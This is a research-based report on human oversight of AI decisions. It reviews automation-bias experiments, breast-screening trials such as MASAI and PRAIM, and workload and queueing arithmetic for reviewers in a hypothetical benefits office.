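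The effect was much smaller in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021), which asked 220 clinicians, mostly psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for invented patients. Five experts had scored each drug for each patient as 0 (worst), 0.5 (fair) or 1 (best). The clinicians averaged 0.36 on their own, 0.38 with a correct recommendation and 0.30 with a wrong one. Only the drop was statistically significant. Two thirds of the simulated system's recommendations were correct, so it would have scored 0.67 on its own, while clinicians who saw its advice averaged 0.36. The clinicians felt equally confident in all three situations.

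Trust may explain part of the contrast with the mammograms. Jacobs and colleagues told the clinicians that each recommendation came from a different model, so they could not learn to trust any one model from its record. Prescribing also leaves more room for personal habit than reading an image does.

### Following the machine and ignoring it

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports a larger experiment that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran with 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Germany and Italy. Each professional chose one applicant to hire or lend to from each of 12 pairs. The applicants were real people who had earlier done a timed addition task or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals earned more if they chose well.

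About a third of the professionals worked without AI. Another third saw grades from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest saw grades from a "generic" model that favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the last group that relying on the generic model could lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair model than the generic one, and followed neither very closely. Even when one applicant had a much better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the grades. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias.

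The generic model still changed who got chosen. Professionals without AI favoured women, while those with the generic model favoured men. The model also pushed choices against Italians. A weak influence can have this effect if it pushes every decision in the same direction, so an organisation can't conclude that its reviewers are correcting a biased system just because they often depart from its advice. The fair model reduced gender bias but not nationality bias, partly because the professionals had their own preferences.

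HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that participants' choices in a University of Washington hiring experiment did mirror the racial bias of simulated AI recommendations. Participants picked three of five candidates to interview, and the four qualified candidates had equal credentials, so a recommendation could easily determine who was picked. The applicants in the Joint Research Centre's study differed in age, education, income and interview score, which gave the professionals other grounds for choosing.

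Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, analysed 106 experiments, measuring effects in standard deviations so that different tasks could be compared. Overall, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than either people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23. Where people were better than the AI at the task, the combination beat people alone by 0.46, and where the AI was better, the combination fell short of the AI alone by 0.54.

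Vaccaro and colleagues discuss an experiment that used the same design for several tasks. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. On bird photos, people were 81% accurate, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. If so, a benefits office should find out whether its officers are more accurate than the model on the claims they receive, because officers who aren't may make the model's decisions worse.

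### Trials with language models

Wrong advice from language models also misleads experts. In a trial summarised by NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI assessed six fictitious patients. They could consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o), and about 70% did. The researchers had inserted serious errors into the suggestions for half of the physicians, and this half scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

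Advice can also help a great deal if reviewers can check it. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) worked with the Los Angeles Superior Court on debt cases in which the defendant never responded. Court staff must check more than a dozen legal requirements per case. The researchers' language-model assistant recommends an answer for each requirement and highlights the supporting lines in the original filings. In a controlled study with 66 law students, those who used the assistant were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster than those who worked alone. The largest gains came on requirements that took a lot of searching, where errors fell by up to 62%.

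The comparison with unaided review matters because unaided review was poor. Worledge and colleagues audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented the judgment. The students also had more time and resources than court staff.

Evidence from everyday practice is thinner. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which a chatbot helped prepare patients' visits to specialists. To check whether the specialists copied from the chatbot, the researchers compared notes written with and without its help. A classifier could barely tell them apart, and diagnoses, tests and treatments did not differ significantly. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but it doesn't show whether the specialists would have noticed a serious mistake.

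### Escalated cases are harder

Most of these experiments gave people a mix of easy and difficult cases. A confidence threshold removes the easy ones, so a reviewer's accuracy on ordinary work overstates how well they will do on the cases escalated to them.

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) had more than 420 people answer questions that tested knowledge, reading and the ability to spot deception, and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered the same questions. Individuals got 44% right overall, and the majority answer among those who saw the same question was right 50% of the time. On the questions where the model was least confident, unaided people got only 28% right. Part of this drop comes from a different mix of topics, but most of it probably reflects difficulty, since questions that confuse the model often confuse people too.

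This leaves little room for routing to improve accuracy. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions, and the model's confidence was a poor guide to which questions those were. When Xu and colleagues used confidence scores to choose between the human and AI answers, accuracy rose from 68.9% for the model alone to 69.3%.

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, studied a system that looks for animals in photos from automatic cameras in the Serengeti and escalates the most uncertain 1% to people. The model was right on 98% of the photos it kept and 58% of those it escalated. Individual volunteers had labelled photos of all kinds with 96% accuracy. When 198 people recruited online judged only escalated photos, without any message about the AI, they got 58% right.

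The two human figures aren't strictly comparable, because the participants were not the original volunteers and the researchers had chosen the photos so that the model was wrong on exactly half. But the pattern within the experiment is also discouraging, because people did worse on the photos where a correction was needed. Without seeing the model's prediction, they were right on 66% of the photos the model got right and on about 50% of those it got wrong, which is no better than chance.

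The benefits office should therefore measure its officers' error rate on held claims that score just below the threshold. If that rate is 12% instead of 4%, the cost rule lowers the threshold from 0.94 to 0.86.

### Telling reviewers that the system was unsure

Bondi and colleagues also tested what to tell people about an escalated case. Each participant judged 80 photos, 20 under each of four conditions. Participants were told that the AI had deferred to a person, shown the AI's prediction, given both pieces of information, or given neither. The table shows how often they were right. The right-hand column is calculated from the averages the study reports.

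| | AI's prediction hidden | AI's prediction shown |
|---|---|---|
| Participants not told that the AI deferred | 58.4% | about 56% |
| Participants told that the AI deferred | 61.9% | about 59% |

Telling people that the model had deferred a photo to them improved their accuracy by about three points, possibly because they expected a difficult photo and concentrated harder. Showing them the model's prediction lowered their accuracy by more than two points. When people weren't told about the deferral, seeing the prediction raised their accuracy by 5.1 points on photos the model had got right and lowered it by 8.7 points on photos it had got wrong.

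These two effects differ in size because people already agreed with most of the model's correct predictions, which left fewer answers to improve. On the photos the model got wrong, more people started with the right answer and could switch to the wrong one. Unsure people were also more likely to follow the model, and escalated cases are the ones that leave people unsure.

Bondi and colleagues don't expect these exact results to hold for other tasks or for experts. Two specialists who took the same test also did better when they knew the AI had deferred, but their other results followed a different pattern.

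### Why people miss rare errors

People searching for something rare tend to miss it more often, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. One reason is that when nearly every proposal is right, opening another document seldom reveals an error, so reviewers stop looking sooner.

*Counting the Bandages* (2026) shows how this can happen, using language models as reviewers. They checked drafts, 30% of which contained a wrong figure. When given the true error rate, they looked something up in all 40 reviews and let no wrong figure through. When told the rate was 3%, they looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of cases. Every reviewer that opened the relevant line corrected the mistake. People may behave differently, and the experiment did not test detection when errors really are rare.

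The other reason is that the same evidence means less when errors are rare. Suppose an officer notices an odd gap in a claimant's payslips, which is five times as common among claims the model got wrong as among those it got right. In the queue of held claims, 150 proposals are wrong and 650 are right, so the odds that this one is wrong are

(150 × 5) : 650, or about 54%

In the random audit of automatic decisions, where 138 of 9,200 are wrong, the odds are

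(138 × 5) : 9,062, or about 7%

An officer who overturns a proposal only if it is more likely wrong than right will overturn the first and confirm the second, even though the evidence is identical. Neither decision is careless, but the officer will miss a larger share of the errors in the audit.

This is an argument for thresholds. The model is wrong on 2.9% of all claims but 19% of held ones, so officers have more reason to look closely at the claims a threshold holds. The advantage shrinks if other triggers fill the queue with claims the model nearly always gets right, or if the provider improves the model and nobody resets the threshold.

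In the experiments, the advice was wrong in 30% of the main mammogram set, a third of the antidepressant recommendations and half of the Serengeti photos. Real reviewers usually meet fewer errors, so in this respect the experiments may make them look better than they are.

### Hiding the proposal until the reviewer has decided

The most direct remedy is to ask officers for their own decision before they see the model's. Bondi and colleagues' results support hiding the prediction, although their participants never saw it afterwards. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) cites work by Buçinca and colleagues in which cognitive forcing, the use of interfaces that make people think before accepting an answer, also reduced over-reliance. Users rate these interfaces less favourably than ones that take less effort, so a team that chooses by user satisfaction will tend to pick one that does less to prevent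 over-reliance.

Xu and colleagues' results point the other way. They showed people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, with short explanations, on the questions where it was least confident. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's own 37.7%. Most of the gain came from people accepting correct suggestions. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the model got right and by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant, on those it got wrong.

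The two studies differ in how well the AI performed relative to people. On the Serengeti photos, the model was right half the time and people did better without it. On Xu and colleagues' low-confidence questions, the model did much better than unaided people. This fits Vaccaro and colleagues' finding that whether combining people and AI helps depends on which does better alone.

The benefits office's model is right on 81% of held claims. If officers working alone get 96% of those claims right, showing them the proposal first would help little and could mislead them. If they get only 75% right, hiding it would deprive them of useful information. Revealing the proposal after the officer has recorded a decision is a reasonable compromise, since the officer can still learn from it and the office can see which decisions changed. This takes longer, because the officer has to work through every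 claim from the beginning.

### Showing confidence and explanations

After the mammogram study, Dratsch suggested showing the probability of each output, according to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). Showing the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average across the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues analysed.

A newer trial is more encouraging. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, had 72 physicians assess six patient cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the six recommendations contained deliberate, serious errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, plus an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light for each recommendation. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to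 13.9).

The rating came from three language models of different families, so it gave the physicians a second opinion rather than ChatGPT's assessment of its own work. This may be why the rating worked, but it may work less well outside the trial, because errors that researchers insert are probably easier for other models to spot than errors the models share. The trial can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the benchmark figure. In the benefits office, every claim held for low confidence already has a low score, so an officer would learn less from seeing the score again than from a fresh check.

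Explanations have a mixed record too. In the antidepressant study, clinicians did worst when a wrong recommendation came with four facts from the patient's history that had supposedly influenced it. They averaged 0.26, compared with 0.30 for wrong recommendations without an explanation and 0.36 without any recommendation. The difference between 0.26 and 0.30 was not significant, so the study shows that such explanations fail to protect people, but not that they make matters worse.

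*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* found that physicians diagnosed radiology cases more accurately when a language model explained its reasoning step by step. Their accuracy was 12.2% higher than without the model and 7.2% higher than with its answer alone. A list of alternative diagnoses did not help as much.

The most likely reason for the conflict is that some explanations make an answer easier to check, while others only make it sound plausible. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) draws this conclusion from studies in which explanations reduced over-reliance when they made checking easier. Worledge and colleagues used the same principle in their court assistant, which shows quotations from the filings instead of free-form reasons. If the benefits office's scanner reads €900 as €9,000, the explanation "income too high" repeats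 the mistake, but a link to the highlighted line on the bank statement lets the officer see the error. Such links help less when the model overlooks a document, because nothing on the screen points to it.

### Training, feedback and second reviewers

Article 14 calls for awareness of automation bias, but there is only weak evidence that training courses are enough. The 44 physicians in the GPT-4o trial had just completed a course and still did worse with flawed advice. Professional experience helped in the mammogram study, but very experienced radiologists still gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

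Reviewers who know more about AI sometimes follow it less. In the antidepressant study, clinicians who said they were extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those with no familiarity. The more familiar clinicians also chose slightly worse treatments on average. This is only a correlation, but it is a reason to avoid training that just teaches reviewers to be suspicious.

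Practice with feedback looks more promising. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the studies that Vaccaro and colleagues had collected and found that only 10 of the 74 told participants the right answer after each case. When participants saw explanations but got no feedback, the human–AI combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31 standard deviations. When they got both, it did better by 0.30, although the estimate is uncertain enough that the true effect could be zero. None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between them may explain these results.

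Feedback is harder to provide at work than in a laboratory. A benefits officer may never hear that a refused claimant won an appeal eight months later, and most wrongly refused claimants may not appeal at all. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's follow-up interviews complained about this lack of feedback and wanted clearer guidance on when to override. The office could send officers the results of appeals and have a specialist team decide a sample of held claims within a week.

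A second reviewer helps if the two reviewers make different mistakes. If each independently catches 60% of wrong proposals, together they will catch 84%. But if each also independently overturns 5% of right proposals, together they will object to nearly 10% of those, so the office needs a good way to settle disagreements. In Xu and colleagues' data, majority voting raised human accuracy on a difficult reading test from 52% to 61%. It didn't help on one test of spotting deception by AI systems (44% for individuals and 42% for the majority), because a vote can't correct a mistake that most people make.

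Two officers who both see the model's proposal before deciding are likely to share its mistakes, and if the second also sees the first's decision, they may copy that too. The Act's rule for remote biometric identification avoids part of this problem by requiring two people to verify a match separately. Separate review can also show where the rules are unclear. In Worledge and colleagues' study, the law students who prepared the answers had written guidelines and training, but they agreed with each other only 88% of the time on whether a debt was too old to enforce and its last payment properly documented. The researchers added a third student's judgment and took the majority.

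## What has routing by risk score achieved in breast-cancer screening?

Breast-cancer screening provides the best evidence that routing by score can work, because researchers have measured what happened to real patients. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* similarly finds that, for tasks such as reading images, the evidence of benefit is strongest in breast screening and colonoscopy, both of which are supported by randomised trials.

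Screening programmes also had second reviewers long before they had AI. In many European countries, two radiologists read every mammogram and either clear it or recall the woman for further tests, such as an ultrasound or a biopsy. Difficult scans go to a consensus meeting. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) cites a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. But the second reading doubles the work, even though nearly all scans are normal and many countries are short of breast radiologists.

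Double reading still misses cancers. Germany's programme detected about 70% of them in 2011–2016, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. Many of the rest are interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next scheduled screening. Interval cancers tend to be more dangerous, and in 20–30% of cases the earlier mammogram turns out to show highly suspicious signs. Radiologists might find some of these cancers sooner if they divided their attention differently.

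### MASAI: one reader or two

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) enrolled women at four sites in southwest Sweden between April 2021 and December 2022. A computer randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary double reading or to AI-supported reading. In the AI group, commercial software called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The scale is meant to put about a tenth of scans at each score, but in the trial only 7.2% scored 10. Scans that the software failed to score went through ordinary double reading.

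The score set the number of readers, and radiologists could also see it while they read. For scans that scored 8 or more, the software could mark suspicious areas, but radiologists were told to turn on the marks only after reading the scan without them. For the riskiest 1% of scans, they were told to recall the woman unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

The table combines results from Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, and Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*. The interval cancer counts come from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

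| | AI-supported reading | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| False positives (women recalled who had no cancer) | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
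| Specificity (share of healthy women whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Screening found 29% more cancers in the AI group (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%), with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false positives. The researchers did not measure the time saved, but Lång and colleagues estimated that, at 50 scans an hour, the first 80,000 women's scans took 4.6 months less of one radiologist's time.

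The result for interval cancers, the trial's main outcome, is weaker than some headlines suggest. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* said that AI "reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12%" in the following years. But the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, so chance could explain the difference, as an expert panel also noted in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. The trial did rule out an increase of more than 20%, the limit the researchers had set in advance. That is a good result for a method that removes nearly half of the readings.

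### Where the radiologists' attention went

In MASAI, at least one radiologist read every scan, so coverage was zero. The risk score determined which scans got a second reading. Lång and colleagues broke down the results for the first 39,996 women in the AI group, excluding the 0.8% of scans without a score.

| Risk score | Share of scans | Radiologists per scan | Cancers found | Scans per cancer |
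|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 76% | One | 6 | About 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 16% | One | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 7% | Two | 208 | 14 |

The researchers deliberately let radiologists see the scores, hoping to take advantage of the low-prevalence effect. They hoped radiologists would raise fewer false alarms on low-scoring scans, knowing that cancer is very rare among them, and look harder at scans scoring 10, where it is common.

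The radiologists often overrode the software. In the full trial, it flagged 655 scans as extra high risk. The radiologists were instructed to recall all of these women except for obvious false alarms, but they recalled only 39%. Recalling everyone flagged would have added about 400 women to the 1,110 recalled in the AI group.

### PRAIM: labelling normal scans and catching doubtful clearances

In Germany's PRAIM study, two radiologists still read the mammograms, and AI changed what they were shown. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 461,818 women screened at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. For 260,739 of them, at least one of the two radiologists used AI software from the company Vara.

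The software labelled the least suspicious 57% of scans "normal" in the radiologist's worklist and provided a "safety net" for the most suspicious 1.5%. It gave no assessment of the scans in between. With the safety net, the radiologist first read the scan without help, and a warning appeared only if they were about to pass it as unsuspicious. The software then showed the suspicious area, and the radiologist could change their assessment or reject the warning. Like cognitive forcing, the safety net hides the system's assessment until the reviewer has decided, but it interrupts only when the two assessments differ.

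Radiologists saw 2,233 warnings and changed their assessment after 1,077 of them. Of the women whose assessments changed, 204 had cancer. Eisemann and colleagues say that screening would otherwise have missed these cancers, although the second radiologist might have caught some. They don't yet know how many of the 1,156 rejected warnings were correct. Radiologists also found 20 cancers among the 154,891 scans in the AI group that the software had labelled normal, or about one in 7,700.

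After statistical adjustment, screening found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The recall rate was about the same, at 37.4 per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without.

These figures depend heavily on the adjustment, because PRAIM was an observational study. Radiologists chose scan by scan whether to use the AI software, and they could see the "normal" labels before choosing. Some used it to read the scans labelled normal and then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because the AI viewer at first couldn't enlarge all four images at once. This left the comparison group with a disproportionate number of suspicious scans. The researchers had to replace their original analysis with one that gives most weight to the kinds of readings found in both groups. Without adjustment, the increase in cancers found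 was only about 8% (6.4 against 6.0 per 1,000), and the recall rate was higher with AI (44.5 against 38.4 per 1,000).

The researchers tested the new analysis on a placebo intervention and correctly found almost no effect. But an adjustment can correct only for differences that researchers have measured. In MASAI, researchers chose at random which women's scans got AI support, so other differences between the groups should be small. PRAIM is therefore weaker evidence that the AI caused the improvement, but better evidence of what trained radiologists do with such a tool when they can decide for each scan whether to use it.

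### CoDoC: letting the software decide some scans

*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (2023) describes CoDoC, a learning-to-defer method from Google researchers that would leave some scans entirely to software. Dvijotham and Cemgil explain in *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* (2023) that CoDoC needs the AI's score, the clinician's opinion and whether the patient had the disease for each past case. From these it learns at which scores the AI is more accurate than the clinician. It typically uses the AI's result when the score is very low or very high and defers to the clinician in between.

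In a simulation on past mammograms from the UK, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives than double reading, missed no more cancers and cut clinicians' workload by 66%. The simulation used decisions that radiologists had made years earlier, so it couldn't show how radiologists would perform if they received only the deferred scans.

CoDoC also failed to improve on two of five commercial systems for tuberculosis screening. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022) report in the paper's preprint that both systems were much better than the radiologists. A more flexible version of CoDoC gained almost nothing even when the researchers trained it on the test cases.

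Later work has moved closer to everyday care. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that Google's mammography AI was tested on 115,973 past mammograms from the UK's National Health Service (NHS), then run live on 9,266 cases at 12 sites without affecting care. The live data differed enough from the past data that the researchers had to recalibrate the threshold. The EDITH trial of AI as a second reader is due to invite nearly 700,000 women, according to BriefTea's *Cambridge trials AI as second reader for NHS breast screening*. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Real potential but not a quick fix* welcomes the trial but warns that it won't fix the immediate shortage of radiologists.

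A risk score can also help decide who gets extra tests after a first check has cleared them. The ScreenTrustMRI trial, described in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026), covered women with a negative mammogram but a high AI risk score. Those who also had an MRI scan had a more than fivefold lower rate of "early detection failure".

### Objections to the trials

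One objection is overdiagnosis, or finding cancers that would never have harmed the patient. In MASAI, screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the other 65 might have been found at the next screening, but some may have been harmless, and all of them count as successes in the sensitivity figure. Hernström and colleagues reply that 53 of the 76 were invasive. The rest were in situ cancers, which haven't spread into surrounding tissue, and both groups had the same number of low-grade in situ cancers, which are the most likely to be harmless. The concern is greater for PRAIM, where in situ cancers made up more than half of the increase. Later screening rounds should help settle the question.

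MASAI also tested routing, visible scores and marks on the images together, so the trial can't show what each contributed. Removing a second reader is unlikely to have increased detection by itself, so the gain probably came from the scores and marks. Routing accounts for the reduction in work, and the trial shows that a programme can safely make that reduction when the remaining reader has the scores and marks.

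Wrong suggestions have misled radiologists in experiments, so automation bias is a worry. Lång and colleagues answer that the false-positive rate did not rise. That addresses women recalled because of a high score, but not women with cancer whom a radiologist cleared because of a low one. The later figures on interval cancers are reassuring about the second group, but Lång and colleagues warn that reliance on AI could become harmful over time. The increase in detection was 20% among the first 80,000 women and 29% in the whole trial, and Hernström and colleagues suggest that growing familiarity and trust may explain the difference. That trust could also make radiologists less careful with low-scoring scans.

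Eisemann and colleagues criticise the earlier trials for their small size and lack of variety. In MASAI, 16 radiologists at one centre read all the scans, using one AI system and one make of mammography machine. PRAIM, with 119 radiologists and machines from five manufacturers, also found more cancers with AI, so MASAI's result is less likely to be peculiar to one clinic. But Clinical Services Journal's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* notes that most of MASAI's radiologists were experienced and that the researchers did not record ethnicity. Up to 35% of the women eligible for screening at the MASAI centre have an immigrant background, and the trial does not show whether the score works as well for them.

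### Why routing worked here

Radiologists in a screening programme use a standard set of images to answer one narrow question: whether to recall the woman. They also find out whether they were right about most recalls through further imaging, and about the rest through biopsies. Many missed cancers eventually cause symptoms and are recorded in a cancer registry, so MASAI's researchers could count mistakes among the women whom everyone had cleared.

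MASAI's radiologists were well trained. Most read more than 5,000 screening scans a year, and only those with more than two years' experience could read alone. They also learned the results of the recalls, a kind of feedback that most experiments on human–AI teams leave out.

Transpara's developers set its thresholds using more than 200,000 examinations from over ten countries, and Vara's developers used a large, separate dataset representative of German screening. Thresholds still need checking after every update. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, a newer version of Transpara gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the version that MASAI used. Neither version gave the top score to more than 45% of interval cancers, so under MASAI's rule most of the cancers that radiologists overlook would get only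 one reading.

Radiologists still read the low-risk scans. Among MASAI's first 80,000 women, they found 36 of the AI group's 244 cancers in scans that scored 1 to 9. If they had skipped only the scans that scored 1 to 7, they would have missed six cancers, or 2.5%. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a similar estimate from Norway, where triage could cut readings by about 70% and miss 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that PRAIM's gain in detection would have fallen only from 17.6% to 16.7% if no radiologist had read the scans labelled normal.

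Although these estimates favour automation, they were calculated from scans that people did read. Lång and colleagues add that leaving the final decision to radiologists meets existing legal requirements, whereas the law on AI reading alone is uncertain. Cost may be another reason to keep radiologists involved. *Cost Effectiveness Analysis of an AI-Assisted Breast Cancer Screening Programme in Singapore* modelled the options and found that AI alone missed the fewest cancers but raised far more false alarms, and that AI-assisted reading was the best value.

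Even when a human reads every scan, some scans may get little attention. In PRAIM, the median reading time was 16 seconds for scans labelled normal, 30 seconds for those without a label and 99 seconds for those in the safety net.

### What benefits, hiring and credit lack

The largest gap is in knowing whether negative decisions were correct. A lender learns whether the people it accepted repay their loans, but not whether those it refused would have. An employer never sees how rejected applicants would have performed, and managers may disagree even about the people they hired. Benefits decisions are closer to screening, because the law defines who is entitled and a specialist can decide a claim again. But no registry identifies wrongly refused claimants two years later, so the office has to look for its own mistakes.

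The tasks are also less uniform than reading mammograms. A benefits claim can depend on a tenancy, business or family arrangement that the form doesn't cover. Job applicants rewrite their CVs to suit the software, a problem that cancer screening doesn't have. The first decision also matters more. A woman whose mammogram looks suspicious gets more tests before anyone treats her for cancer, while a rejected job applicant usually gets no further review.

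The starting points differ too. MASAI saved work because Swedish screening already had two readers for every scan. If the benefits office copied MASAI's rule, one officer would read each of the 9,200 claims that score 0.94 or more, and two would read each of the other 800. Officers would then do 10,800 readings a day instead of 800.

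## Do reviewers have the time and authority to override?

A benefits officer who notices a wrong refusal still needs the means to change it. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that a person can reliably reduce a system's risks only under four conditions:

- Causal power: the person can change what the system does or what follows from it. A broken stop button gives no power, and neither does an office that ignores its reviewers' objections.
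- Epistemic access: the person knows enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong and which action would prevent it.
- Self-control: the person can choose any of the available actions and carry it out. Someone too tired or bored to pay attention can't.
- Fitting intentions: the person wants to reduce the risk. An officer who mainly wants to clear the queue falls short here.

All four come in degrees, and how much of each is enough depends on the system. Sterz and colleagues also require the first three before they call someone morally responsible for an outcome. On that view, an office that gives its officers no time to read a claim can't fairly blame them for missing the error in it. People seem to see their own role similarly. In an experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), people oversaw a drone that crashed, and those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable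 and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash.

A confidence threshold only determines which claims reach an officer, so it meets none of the four conditions by itself. It can help with the second only if the office employs enough officers, because an officer with fewer claims to read can learn more about each.

People can also have the knowledge and the right intentions but lack authority. Ofqual, England's exams regulator, had an external advisory group for its 2020 grading algorithm, but according to the EDPS, the group could not change how Ofqual used it. The Royal Statistical Society offered to help review the method, and Ofqual responded with non-disclosure agreements.

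### How many minutes does each claim get?

At a threshold of 0.94, the benefits office escalates 8% of its 10,000 daily claims, or 800, for review. Suppose a proper review takes 12 minutes, enough to open the bank statements, compare them with the tenancy agreement and write down a reason. The reviews then take 160 hours a day. An officer with six hours a day for reviewing can do 30, so the office needs 27 officers. The other triggers add to this. For example, randomly sampling 1% of the automatic decisions adds 92 reviews a day, which takes about three more officers.

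If the office has only ten officers, they have 4.5 minutes per claim. If escalations double, this falls to 2.25 minutes, which is hardly enough to open the documents. Sterz and colleagues point out that time pressure first reduces what reviewers know and in extreme cases removes their power to act, for example when the override option is on the screen for only a split second.

The ten officers could instead take the full 12 minutes and let the queue grow. They would finish 300 claims a day and leave 500. By the end of the third day, 1,500 claims would be waiting, and a new one would wait five working days. The office's rules allow four days, two for an officer and two for a team leader, before the software makes an interim payment and keeps holding the claim. After that, most held claimants would receive the interim payment by default, at least for the time being, because nobody had responded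 in time.

A third option is to escalate less. At a threshold of 0.78, officers get 200 claims a day and have up to 18 minutes for each. The system then makes 210 wrong automatic decisions instead of 138. If officers get 4% of the 200 claims wrong, the office makes 218 mistakes in total. At 0.94, hurried officers with an error rate of h make 800h mistakes, for a total of

138 + 800h

This exceeds 218 once h is above 10%. So if rushing pushes officers' error rate past 10%, the office would make fewer mistakes by sending them a quarter as many claims. The comparison somewhat favors the lower threshold, because a 4% error rate is optimistic for the 200 lowest-scoring claims. But it shows that a stricter threshold can lead to more wrong decisions if the office doesn't hire more officers to review the extra claims.

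### Why queues grow near full load

Twenty-seven officers can do 810 reviews a day, ten more than the office expects to need. This looks adequate until the number of claims varies. For an officer with a separate queue, the waiting formula from the purchasing example simplifies to

average wait = review time × u / (1 − u)

where u is the share of the officer's reviewing time that is already taken up. With 12-minute reviews, the waits are as follows.

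| Share of time taken up | Average wait before the officer opens a claim |
|---|---|
| 50% | 12 minutes |
| 80% | 48 minutes |
| 90% | 1 hour 48 minutes |
| 95% | 3 hours 48 minutes |
| 99% | 19 hours 48 minutes, or more than three working days |

Raising an officer's load from 50% to 80% adds 36 minutes to the wait, while raising it from 95% to 99% adds 16 hours. Claims arrive in bunches, and an officer catches up during the gaps between them. At 99% there are almost no gaps, so claims from one bunch are still waiting when the next arrives. The formula applies to claims that arrive at random and take widely varying times to review. Steadier work shortens the waits, but they still climb steeply near full load.

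Sharing one queue among all the officers shortens waits a great deal. Under the same assumptions, claims wait an average of about 33 minutes with 27 officers, 6.5 minutes with 28 and 1.5 minutes with 30. A half-hour wait hardly matters for a housing benefit claim, though it would matter for a scan in an emergency department.

The benefits office should worry more about how slowly a backlog clears when officers are already near capacity. Suppose the model handles a new claim form poorly and escalates 1,600 claims in one day. The 27 officers would end the day with 790 claims left over. They can review only ten extra claims a day, so catching up would take 79 working days. Thirty officers would have 700 left over and could review 100 extra a day, so they would catch up in seven working days. But the three additional officers would look idle on an ordinary day, which would make their jobs easy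 to cut from the budget.

### When every case escalates at once

The waiting formula also treats escalations as independent. But they can share a cause, as they did during a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025. It affected nearly a third of the city and switched off many traffic lights.

Waymo runs driverless taxis there. Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it can go, and waits for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. The power cut also caused a spike in these requests. The backlog delayed the answers, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

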